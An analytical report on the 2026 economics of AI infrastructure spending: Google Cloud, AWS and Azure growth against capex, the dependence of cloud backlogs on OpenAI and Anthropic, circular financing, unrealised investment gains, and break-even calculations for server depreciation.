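Google Cloud has the strongest results. Alphabet told investors in April that the unit's revenue grew 63% to $20.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and its operating income tripled to $6.6 billion. Its operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue, rose from 17.8% to 32.9%. Some investors had expected AI to reduce cloud margins because it needs expensive equipment.

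AI products for businesses contributed most to the growth. Revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models rose by nearly 800%, but Alphabet gave no dollar amount, so the size of the increase in dollars is unknown. Google also earned more from renting out TPUs and GPUs, from ordinary cloud services such as data analysis and cybersecurity, and from its Workspace office software. Customers exceeded their initial commitments by 45%, which suggests they were using what they had signed up for.

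Finance chief Anat Ashkenazi attributed the higher margin mainly to fast revenue growth and more efficient operations. But the margin excludes the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models, which Alphabet doesn't assign to any segment. In the first quarter, Google Services and Google Cloud together earned $47.2 billion, Alphabet's smaller ventures lost $2.1 billion, and Alphabet as a whole earned $39.7 billion. The remaining $5.4 billion difference is unassigned spending, including that development. If Google Cloud were charged the full $5.4 billion, its operating income would fall to $1.2 billion. That would overstate its share, since Search and the Gemini app use the same models, but Google Cloud does depend on that development to sell Gemini.

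| Google Cloud, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 20.0 | about 25 | 30.7 |
| Growth from a year earlier | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Operating income, $ billion | 6.6 | – | 11.1 |
| Backlog, $ billion | 462 | 514 | 561 |

In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) credits the second quarter's growth to demand for AI infrastructure and products. Alphabet's revenue rose in the third quarter, but its net income fell (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The margin reached 36.2% that quarter, up from 23.7% a year earlier.

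### What is in the backlog?

The backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter, partly because Alphabet began to include sales of TPU hardware. Google used to offer TPUs only as a cloud service in its own data centres, but it now also sells complete systems to customers who install them elsewhere. Alphabet said ordinary cloud contracts still made up most of the backlog but didn't say how much was hardware.

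Since then the backlog has grown by about 10% a quarter. 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on Alphabet's October earnings call, puts it at $561 billion and says that Google expects to recognise just over 55% of it as revenue within 24 months. That is about $309 billion, or $154 billion a year, compared with $123 billion for Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. If Google and its customers keep to these contracts, Google Cloud's average revenue over the next two years will be at least 25% higher than it is now, even without new business.

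In April, Google expected to recognise just over 50% of a smaller backlog, or about $231 billion, as revenue within 24 months. Since then, the amount due within two years has risen by about $78 billion, while the amount due later has risen by about $21 billion. Hardware may explain some of the larger near-term increase, because Alphabet expects to deliver most of the TPU systems in 2027.

Alphabet's quarterly filing reports a backlog of $567.7 billion for the whole company. About 3% of that is a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). A few AI companies account for much of the rest, which makes the total less secure than its size suggests.

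TPU sales also complicate the revenue figures, because revenue from them isn't a return on Google's data centres. Google buys the parts for these systems as inventory, so their cost isn't capex. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, calling TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to third-quarter growth. Kurian added that growth was very strong without them, but gave no figure.

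Google Cloud's revenue was $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If TPU systems brought in $3 billion a year later, the rest of the business grew by about 82%, the same rate as in the second quarter. For the rest to have grown by only 63%, as in the first quarter, TPU systems would have had to bring in $6 billion. So hardware sales could account for all of the speed-up since spring, but the rest of the cloud business would still be growing very fast.

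### How does the growth compare with the capex?

One rough test is to annualise the increase in Google Cloud's results, which means multiplying a quarter's increase by four, and divide it by what Alphabet spent over the previous twelve months. For the third quarter:

revenue: (30.7 − 15.2) × 4 = about $62 billion a year

operating income: (11.1 − 3.6) × 4 = about $30 billion a year

| $ billion | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
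|---|---|---|
| Annualised rise in Google Cloud revenue | 31 | 62 |
| Annualised rise in Google Cloud operating income | 18 | 30 |
| Alphabet's capex, previous 12 months | 110 | 160 |
| Revenue rise ÷ capex | 28% | 39% |
| Operating income rise ÷ capex | 16% | 19% |

Both ratios improved even though capex grew by 45% between the two periods. For every $100 of Alphabet's capex over the year to September, Google Cloud's annual operating income rose by about $19. This isn't a true rate of return, because part of the capex went to Alphabet's other businesses and the increase in income also had other causes.

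The ratios could be too low because revenue lags behind spending. Some of the $160 billion went to buildings that haven't opened and servers that Google hasn't switched on, and some of this year's growth came from machines bought with earlier budgets. Dividing by Alphabet's 2025 capex of $91.5 billion instead gives 68% for revenue and 33% for operating income. The right figure depends on how long Google takes to put new equipment into use, which it doesn't disclose. The calculation also includes the cost of new machines used by Search, YouTube and the Gemini app, but none of the revenue from those products.

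Other problems make the ratios too high. Not all of Google Cloud's growth comes from AI, and some comes from Wiz, a security company that Google bought in March. Google also earns revenue on computing it rents from other companies. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July earnings call with a Chinese summary, says that Alphabet uses suppliers such as SpaceX to serve large customers until its own capacity is ready. This computing is expensive in the short term, and Alphabet expects to use more in the fourth quarter, which will reduce the cloud margin.

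Depreciation lags too. In the third quarter, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capex, and Alphabet generally gives them a useful life of six years:

51.4 × 0.65 ÷ 6 = $5.6 billion a year

One quarter's purchases will therefore add about $1.4 billion to Alphabet's costs in every quarter for six years, not counting the buildings. Google Cloud will bear only part of that, but Alphabet is buying this much or more every quarter, so revenue has to keep rising to hold profit steady.

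### Is AI helping Google Search?

*Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Over the same period, Google gave AI a larger role in search results. The number of searches grew faster in the third quarter than at any time in the previous five years, but Google isn't earning much from the extra use.

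According to 网易, Alphabet's managers said in October that the slowdown was partly due to AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation instead of listing links. AI Mode searches were growing quickly but bringing in less money for now, they said. They also cited exchange rates and weaker advertising in some industries. Google is now adding advertisements to more AI results.

The advertising figures fit that explanation. Rijo reports that clicks on Google's ads rose by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, while the average price per click rose by 4% in both periods. The slowdown therefore came from the number of clicks.

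Some investors fear that Google is spending heavily to replace profitable searches with less profitable ones. But without AI Mode, Google might have lost those searches to ChatGPT and other chatbots. The return on its spending would then be the revenue it kept, which won't show up as growth. Nobody outside Google can measure that retained revenue, and Google itself can only estimate it.

Alphabet's total operating income has barely grown this year. It was $39.7 billion in the first quarter, $40.8 billion in the second and $40.6 billion in the third. Google Cloud's rose by $4.5 billion between the first and third quarters, so the rest of the company earned less. Operating income outside Google Cloud also fell from about $31.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $30.5 billion a year later, excluding a $3.5 billion European fine in 2025 and $1.0 billion of fines this year, so Google Cloud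 accounted for all of Alphabet's underlying profit growth.

Investing.com analyst Thomas Monteiro said AI spending had previously affected only Alphabet's cash flow, but "this quarter it started showing up in profits too" (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*). That is plausible because depreciation is rising across the company, but higher pay and marketing costs also reduce profit.

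### Amazon and Microsoft

AWS is larger than Google Cloud but growing more slowly. Its revenue rose 28% year over year to $37.6 billion in the first quarter, 37% in the second, and 39.3% to $46.0 billion in the third. Amazon reports that AWS's third-quarter operating income was $17.8 billion, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating margin therefore rose from about 35% to 39%.

Microsoft's Azure grew 40% in the first quarter and 48% in the third. The table applies the same test to all three businesses, using their parent companies' total capital spending.

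| July–September 2026 | Google Cloud | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 30.7 | 46.0 | 33.2 |
| Growth from a year earlier | 103% | 39% | 48% |
| Annualised rise in revenue, $ billion | 62 | 52 | 43 |
| Parent company's capex, previous 12 months, $ billion | 160 | 211 | 156 |
| Revenue rise ÷ capex | 39% | 25% | 28% |

The three businesses' combined annualized revenue is about $157 billion higher than a year ago, which is 30% of the $527 billion their parent companies spent. The comparison is unfair to Amazon, whose capex also pays for warehouses, and to Microsoft, whose Copilot and Office revenue isn't included in Azure's. Azure's growth also depends on how many of the new servers Microsoft gives it.

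Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. AWS's annualised revenue was 8.9% higher in the third quarter than in the second, according to 鲍. Continuing at that pace would be just enough:

1.089 × 1.089 × 1.089 × 1.089 = 1.41, an increase of 41% a year

AWS would have to add about twice as much revenue each quarter by late 2028 as it does now. On these assumptions, its annual revenue would rise from about $176 billion in 2026 to about $345 billion in 2028. AWS's backlog of $578 billion, more than double its level a year earlier, makes the forecast more believable. But its quarterly revenue grew by about $4.6 billion between the first and second quarters and only $3.8 billion between the second and third, a less encouraging trend than the annual growth rate suggests.

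### How much of the revenue comes from AI?

Microsoft has given the clearest figure. In April, it said that its AI revenue had reached an annual run rate of $37 billion, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. That is about a fifth of the $190 billion that Microsoft then planned for capital spending in 2026, although not all of that spending was for AI. The figure shows that customers are paying substantial amounts for AI, but it doesn't measure profit.

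AI revenue is also hard to separate from other cloud revenue. A company that builds an AI agent on AWS also pays for storage, databases and ordinary processors. Platformonomics reports that, according to Amazon, customers use more of these services as they spend more on AI. Leaving them out of AI revenue would understate the effect of AI, but counting all of them would include business that AWS would have won anyway.

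Cloud companies often report how many tokens their customers use instead. In the third quarter, Google's models processed almost 32 billion tokens a minute for customers who connected to them directly, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Token use on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, grew nearly 17-fold, while the largest US companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. Those two figures cover different groups of customers, so we can't use them to calculate a price. But they illustrate why token counts are a poor substitute for revenue, since usage can grow much faster than what customers pay.

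### Meta's case

Meta expects to earn back its AI spending mainly through advertising. Better models can choose posts that keep people in its apps longer and advertisements that they are more likely to act on. In July 2025, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that a new model for choosing advertisements had increased conversions (purchases or other actions that the advertiser wanted) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

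Meta can test such claims well by showing one group of users advertisements chosen by the new model, showing a similar group those chosen by the old one, and comparing the results. Outsiders see only the results Meta publishes, so they can't tell how much computing the new model needed or whether a smaller model would have done almost as well. The gains from separate tests may also overlap, so adding them up could exaggerate the total.

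Meta's reported revenue isn't enough to tell whether the spending is working, because revenue also rises when the economy grows, when more people join or when Meta shows more advertisements. A 5% increase in conversions may not raise revenue by 5%. If it did, it would be worth about $10 billion a year, based on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. That is a lot of money for one improvement, but Meta plans to spend $135–145 billion on capex in 2026 alone, so it needs many lasting gains of that size.

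Meta also hopes to earn money directly from its Muse AI. In October, the company said Muse takes a great deal of computing to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta said this would make Muse profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". That forecast depends on cheaper computing and large sales that Meta doesn't have yet, so it isn't evidence of a return on the money already spent.

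Meta could also sell computing to other companies. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that outsiders often asked Meta for computing or paid access to its models, and that Meta could sell them some if it built too much. This gives Meta some protection if its own AI products disappoint, but much less if the whole industry builds too much, because other companies would be selling their excess computing at the same time. For now Meta also buys computing, and Amazon lists it among the companies that recently signed new agreements with AWS.

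### Are they really short of capacity?

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft say they could sell more computing if they had it. Alphabet said in April that its cloud revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand". Microsoft's Amy Hood said much the same in October, as Chittum reports. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy said AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year, and that customers were "gobbling it up", according to D'Innocenzio.

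The companies' behaviour and results support their managers' claim that computing capacity is short. Managers do have an obvious reason to make that claim, since a shortage justifies more spending and excuses disappointing sales. But Alphabet is renting expensive computing from other companies, which would make little sense if its own servers were idle. Margins at Google Cloud and AWS are rising, whereas companies with too much capacity usually have to cut prices. Revenue growth has also sped up as new capacity has opened, as we would expect if a shortage had been limiting sales.

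Revenue doesn't depend as closely on new capacity as the companies imply. In the third quarter, Azure beat Microsoft's growth forecast even though some of the new capacity was late. If capacity were the only limit, growth should have fallen short. Microsoft may have given Azure servers it had intended for its own products, or Azure may have sold more services that don't need AI chips.

The shortage also depends on the companies' own choices. Alphabet gives priority to developing its most advanced AI models, then divides the remaining computing capacity among Search, YouTube and Google Cloud, according to StatementDog. It could serve more cloud customers now if it trained fewer models. So "short of capacity" means that Alphabet can't meet all of its internal and external demand, and only the external demand comes from paying customers.

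Google is selling TPU systems to others even though it is short of computing capacity itself. A likely reason is that buildings and electricity limit Google more than chips do. A customer with its own data centre supplies the building and electricity, so Google can make a sale it would otherwise have had to postpone. Amazon plans to start selling its Trainium chips outside AWS at the end of 2027.

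Even a real shortage can make future demand look higher than it will be. Customers who fear they won't get enough computing capacity may reserve more than they need, then cut back once supply improves. Long contracts slow these cuts, but customers can still stop signing new ones.

### What would weaker demand look like?

The clearest warning of weaker demand would be slower revenue growth while new data centres kept opening on time, particularly if price cuts were also reducing margins. Slower growth alone wouldn't prove that demand had weakened, because delays in opening data centres also slow growth. Higher depreciation can reduce margins too, so falling rental prices for the same chips would be better evidence than falling margins alone.

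Contracts could show a change before revenue does. In the first quarter, Google's customers used 45% more than they had committed to, so a drop below their commitments would be a serious warning sign. So would a backlog that stopped growing, or customers repeatedly moving deliveries to later years. Such delays may not show up in the total backlog, because a postponed contract stays in it at full value.

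If the companies had more computing capacity than they needed, they would probably let their expensive short-term rental contracts expire first, then order fewer chips. By late October, none of the three cloud companies had reported falling demand.

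## How much of the demand depends on OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, account for more than a third of the combined backlog of Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud. The share could be higher, because Google's backlog may include more than the minimum that Anthropic has promised to pay. They account for nearly half of Microsoft's backlog. Anthropic's customers now pay it more than it spends on computing, while OpenAI seems to depend more on money from investors.

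### Microsoft's backlog with and without OpenAI

In April, Microsoft reported a backlog of $627 billion, 99% more than a year earlier. Without OpenAI it had grown by 26%. These two growth rates give a minimum for OpenAI's share. The backlog a year earlier was about $315 billion, and if none of that came from OpenAI, the calculation in billions of dollars is:

other customers: 315 × 1.26 = 397

OpenAI: 627 − 397 = 230, or 37% of the total

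If OpenAI already had contracts in the earlier backlog, its share in April was higher. Cloud Wars quotes a Microsoft slide from January that gives OpenAI's share as roughly 45%, or about $281 billion.

Most of this came from one agreement. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German report on Microsoft's results. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that the backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion that quarter.

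The 26% also includes Anthropic, which had committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. If Microsoft counted all of that in its backlog and OpenAI's share was still 45%, the backlog from everyone else grew by only about 15%.

Microsoft has become a little less dependent on the two developers since then. Its backlog rose by $51 billion between March and June, and the whole increase came from customers other than the companies developing the most advanced AI models, according to *Microsoft*, a newsletter post by techstock01 on the July results. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives a backlog of $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% from a year earlier. That growth rate will soon fall, because the next quarter will be compared with one that already included the OpenAI agreement. If the backlog is still $677 billion at the end of December, its annual growth will be 8%.

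OpenAI's share in September was probably between 37% and 42%. It was 42% if the $281 billion hadn't changed since January. It was 37% if we subtract the $34 billion of revenue that Microsoft earned from OpenAI between July 2025 and September 2026. That subtracts too much, because some of the revenue came before January. Both figures assume that OpenAI signed no large new contracts with Microsoft.

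OpenAI's contract also affects later years more than the next 12 months. In April, Microsoft expected to recognise about 25% of its backlog as revenue within 12 months. That part had grown by 39% from a year earlier, while the rest had grown by 138%.

### What Anthropic owes each company

Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, so it has had to disclose its large contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts in the company's 2 November filing. The table compares them with the three cloud providers' backlogs at the end of September.

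| $ billion | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 677 | 578 | 561 | 1,816 |
| Anthropic's minimum | 44.9 | 110.0 | 121.3 | 276.2 |
| OpenAI (estimate) | 247–281 | 138 | Not published | About 385–419 |
| Share from the two developers | 43–48% | About 43% | At least 22% | About 36–38% |

The shares are approximate. Anthropic and Google changed their contract as late as October, so Google's September backlog may not include all of the $121.3 billion.

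AWS and OpenAI announced a $38 billion agreement in November 2025. In February 2026, they expanded it by $100 billion over eight years. The expansion includes about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, which Amazon expects OpenAI to start using in 2027. OpenAI's commitments and Anthropic's minimum commitment total $248 billion, or about 43% of AWS's backlog. The share is slightly lower if OpenAI has already used some of the computing.

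Amazon also announced that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of capacity. But Anthropic's minimum payment averages $11 billion a year, which would cover about 1.3 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. Any spending beyond that minimum depends on how much Anthropic grows.

Anthropic's share of Google's backlog could be much larger than 22%. Anthropic expects to use another $125–150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, which it left out of its table of obligations. If the backlog includes that computing, Anthropic's share is 44–48%.

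The minimums are firmer than many cloud commitments. If Anthropic spends less than it promised at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Microsoft has less protection, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Late construction could therefore shrink Microsoft's backlog as well as delay the revenue.

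### How much they already pay

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). This includes OpenAI's payments for computing and the share of its own revenue that it owes Microsoft.

OpenAI also accounts for much of Microsoft's growth. It brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June, an average of $6 billion a quarter, and the latest quarter was $4 billion above that average. Azure's quarterly revenue rose by about $10.8 billion over the past year. If most of OpenAI's payments count as Azure revenue, OpenAI may have supplied more than a third of that growth. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an estimate based on Microsoft's filings that OpenAI provides around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue.

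At the end of September, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion, up from $6.0 billion in June. That is about two months of revenue, which is normal for a large business customer.

### How circular financing works

Circular financing means that a supplier gives or lends money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show how this can happen with computing:

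1. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an overview of the company's finances.
2. In the same month, Anthropic signed the contract to spend at least $110 billion with AWS over ten years.
3. The contract entered AWS's backlog.
4. Amazon can show investors the larger backlog as evidence that its new data centres will have customers, which supports more capex.
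5. As Anthropic uses the computing, it pays AWS, and Amazon records revenue. Some of that money may have come from Amazon.

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft buys Nvidia chips for Azure, so some of Nvidia's investment could return to it through Anthropic and Microsoft.

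This arrangement is harmless if the developer has enough paying customers of its own. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer that receives $20 billion a year from its customers and spends $12 billion of that on computing. The developer could pay its computing bill without the investment, which mainly gives the cloud company a share of any future profits.

Now suppose the developer has no customers. It spends the $5 billion on computing, and the cloud company records $5 billion of revenue. But the cloud company has only received its own money back, and it has paid for the servers and electricity. Once the $5 billion is spent, the revenue stops, and the cloud company's shares in the developer may be worthless. The backlog would look the same in both cases, so investors need to know where the developer gets its money.

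Amazon's investments are too small to pay for Anthropic's whole contract. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter series on Anthropic's filings, reports that Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025. Adding the full $25 billion agreed in April would bring the total to $33 billion, or 30% of the $110 billion contract. But the $25 billion alone would cover more than two years of average minimum payments, so it could hide a shortage of customers for a while.

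Suppliers can also support a customer by guaranteeing its debts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying the lease, Broadcom could have to repay lenders for chips it helped sell.

### Can Anthropic pay?

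Anthropic's revenue currently covers its computing costs. In the third quarter it took in $17.0 billion and spent 58% of that, $9.9 billion, on computing and infrastructure. After other costs, it had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune. At this level of spending, it needs little outside money to keep operating.

But Anthropic's computing costs rose by 77% from the previous quarter, while its revenue rose by 47%. If both kept growing at those rates, computing costs would exceed revenue within three quarters. Fortune reports that Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for its loss, so costs may grow more slowly when cheaper capacity opens.

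Anthropic's November filing listed $895.4 billion of future commitments, about 13 times its annualised revenue. The minimum owed to the three large cloud companies is only 31% of that total. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, so Anthropic may be able to avoid some of the spending. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much lower figure from an October filing, though it may not cover the same types of contract.

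Anthropic doesn't have to pay all of this soon. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion, but it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay them even if its revenue stopped growing.

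The later payments require much more growth. Between October 2027 and December 2030, they average:

(451.6 − 70.7) ÷ 3.25 years = $117 billion a year

To keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need to average about $200 billion in annual revenue over that period, three times its current rate. That seems achievable given that its revenue grew 47% in one quarter, but it would be very difficult if growth soon slowed to an ordinary software company's rate.

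### Can OpenAI pay?

Outsiders know less about OpenAI's finances. The Financial Times reported on 8 October that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion. They had raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with that of Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, counts sales through cloud partners. Shares in several suppliers of AI computing fell on the day of the report, with CoreWeave down 8% and Oracle down 6%.

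At the end of the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, or about $12.5 billion a quarter. Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI that quarter, but the amount OpenAI owed it rose by $1.2 billion, so OpenAI probably paid Microsoft about $8.8 billion in cash, or about 70% of its revenue. The real percentage was probably higher, because OpenAI's average revenue over the quarter would have been below its rate at the end.

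OpenAI also has to pay its staff and other computing suppliers, so it almost certainly needs investors' money and looks closer to the risky form of circular financing than Anthropic does. But its customers pay it a great deal, and part of what it pays Microsoft is a share of revenue, which should fall if its sales fall.

OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. At its current reported revenue of $40 billion a year, the commitment would take all of its revenue for more than six years, so its revenue would have to grow for it to pay other suppliers too.

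### Why profits rise when nobody sells any shares

The cloud companies' stakes in AI developers can also increase their reported profits. Suppose a company pays $5 billion for 10% of a developer, which values the developer at $50 billion. A year later, other investors buy similar shares at a price that values the developer at $150 billion. The company's stake is now worth $15 billion, so it reports a gain of $10 billion even though it has sold nothing and received no cash. If the developer's value later falls, the company reports a loss.

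Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. Amazon's first-quarter net income of $30.3 billion included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investments. With tax at 21%, the gain added about $13 billion, so Amazon would have earned about $17 billion without it, almost the same as a year earlier. Operating income, which excludes such gains and is a better measure of the business, rose by 30%.

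Amazon's cash flow statement removes these gains by subtracting $15.6 billion of non-operating income for the quarter, because that income brought in no operating cash. Amazon therefore can't spend the gain on Anthropic on data centres unless it sells some of its stake or borrows against it.

Alphabet reported $37.7 billion of other income in the same quarter, nearly as much as its $39.7 billion of operating income. Most of this was unrealised gains on its stakes in private companies. Google is an investor in Anthropic, but that total covers all of Alphabet's holdings, so it doesn't show how much came from AI developers.

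Microsoft's net income rose 32% in the third quarter, but only 18% excluding the effect of its OpenAI investment. The investment added $0.2 billion to profit that quarter, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier.

The same rise in value can produce a loss for the developer. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into its shares, according to Fortune. As the shares become more valuable, Anthropic's obligation to the noteholders grows. That charge didn't use cash either.

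### What if one developer could not pay?

A guaranteed minimum payment would be worth little to Microsoft if OpenAI ran out of money. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft could lose up to $7.2 billion it was already owed, about a fifth of one quarter's net income. It would also lose around $10 billion of revenue a quarter and have to remove roughly 40% of its backlog, and its OpenAI stake would fall in value. Microsoft could save some of the cost of running the servers by switching them off, but depreciation would continue.

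Much of the backlog is for computing that the cloud companies haven't built yet. They could cancel or postpone some chip orders, so they wouldn't lose the full value of the contracts. Unfinished buildings would be harder to cancel, and the companies would still owe rent on long leases.

If the owner of a finished data centre lost OpenAI or Anthropic as a customer, it would look for another. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon expects AWS to stay short of capacity through 2027, and that chief executive Andy Jassy said in July that "the demand we already have for 2028 is striking". OpenAI pays Microsoft about $40 billion a year. The annualised revenue of Google Cloud, AWS and Azure rose by about $157 billion over the past year, so at that pace their combined growth would replace OpenAI's payments in about three months.

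Even in a strong market, replacing a customer costs money. If a developer stopped paying $10 billion a year for a site and the owner took six months to find a new customer, who paid 20% less, the owner would lose $6 billion of revenue in the first year and $2 billion in each later year. Nvidia GPUs would probably be easiest to rent out again, because many customers already have software that runs on them. A new customer might have to adapt its software to run on Trainium chips or TPUs.

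How easily the owner could find a replacement would also depend on why the developer failed. If OpenAI lost its users to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing to serve them and might take over OpenAI's data centres. Microsoft's backlog grew between March and June without any contribution from the leading developers, which is some evidence that customers in general want more computing.

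If businesses and consumers instead decided that AI wasn't worth its price, OpenAI's competitors would need less computing too. They might stop renting extra capacity just as OpenAI's servers became available, and rental prices would fall. The current shortage offers little protection against this, because OpenAI and Anthropic cause much of that shortage.

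## How much would the investment have to earn?

Assets that cost $725 billion would have to bring in roughly $160 billion a year, before electricity, staff and other running costs, to pay for themselves and return 10%. That assumes servers stay useful for six years. If they last only three, the amount rises to about $240 billion. Rental prices in 2026 suggest that older AI chips can earn money for more than three years, but most AI chips are too new for anyone to know whether they will last six.

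### A break-even calculation

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It treats the $725 billion as a single purchase, with 65% spent on equipment that lasts six years and 35% on buildings that last 25. Alphabet and Microsoft report similar splits, and Microsoft now uses a 25-year life for its buildings.

equipment: 725 × 0.65 ÷ 6 = $78.5 billion a year

buildings: 725 × 0.35 ÷ 25 = $10.2 billion a year

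Depreciation is therefore about $89 billion a year. If the assets earned only that much, the companies would get their money back over time but gain nothing from having invested it. A 10% return on the initial sum adds $72.5 billion:

78.5 + 10.2 + 72.5 = $161 billion a year

This simple method sets the target somewhat too high, because it charges 10% on the full $725 billion every year, even after the companies have recovered much of it. A loan-style calculation charges the return only on the money still outstanding. For an asset with a life of *n* years and a required return of *r*, the yearly amount is:

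cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The total is then about $136 billion a year, or $217 billion if the equipment lasts three years. The rest of this section uses the simple method because its parts are easier to follow.

| Assumption changed | Depreciation, $ billion a year | Return, $ billion a year | Total, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 73 | 161 |
| Equipment lasts five years | 104 | 73 | 177 |
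| Equipment lasts four years | 128 | 73 | 200 |
| Equipment lasts three years | 167 | 73 | 240 |
| Buildings last 15 years | 95 | 73 | 168 |
| Required return is 5% | 89 | 36 | 125 |
| Required return is 15% | 89 | 109 | 197 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The required earnings depend more on how long the equipment lasts than on anything else in the table, and hardly at all on how long the buildings last. If the companies expected the equipment to last six years and earned $161 billion a year, but had to replace it after three, they would not even cover their depreciation.

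Idle capacity also raises the amount that the capacity in use must earn, because a server loses value whether or not anyone uses it. If a fifth of the capacity sat idle, the rest would have to earn 25% more to reach $161 billion. At unchanged prices, earnings would fall to $129 billion and the return to 5.6%. The return would fall to zero if about 45% of the capacity were idle.

Delays have a similar effect. A server that waits six months for a building or a grid connection loses a twelfth of a six-year life, but a sixth of a three-year one. Amy Hood has pointed out that Microsoft can order fewer chips if demand weakens, but that doesn't help with chips it has already bought.

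### From earnings to revenue

Running costs come on top. At Foxconn's prices, data centres worth $725 billion would use about $20 billion of electricity a year. That brings the total to about $181 billion before staff, repairs, software development and tax. If all running costs together took 30% of revenue, the companies would need:

161 ÷ 0.70 = $230 billion of revenue a year

The 30% is only an example, and the real share varies by business. Renting out bare servers takes few staff, while selling an AI assistant also involves developing and marketing it.

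On the same assumptions, the $527 billion that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft spent in the year to September would have to bring in $117 billion a year, plus enough to cover running costs. The annualised revenue of their cloud businesses rose by $157 billion, which leaves $40 billion, or about 25% of the new revenue, for running costs. The three companies look close to break-even, but the margin of error is large because some of the spending was for other businesses and some of the new revenue came from older or rented machines.

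Not all of the required revenue has to be new. Some of the spending replaces old servers that already support sales, and some protects revenue the companies might otherwise lose. Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, thinks protection is the main purpose. He argues that each company needs AI to defend its main business, even if the AI products lose money (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). If he's right, the spending could be sensible for each company and still leave shareholders no better off than before the AI race began.

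### How long do the companies expect servers to last?

In the early 2020s, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all extended the useful lives of their servers from three or four years to six, according to theCUBE Research. Since then their policies have diverged.

| Company | Life used for servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally six years | – |
| Amazon | Five to six years | Shortened the life of some servers in 2025 |
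| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Extended from five years in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | – |

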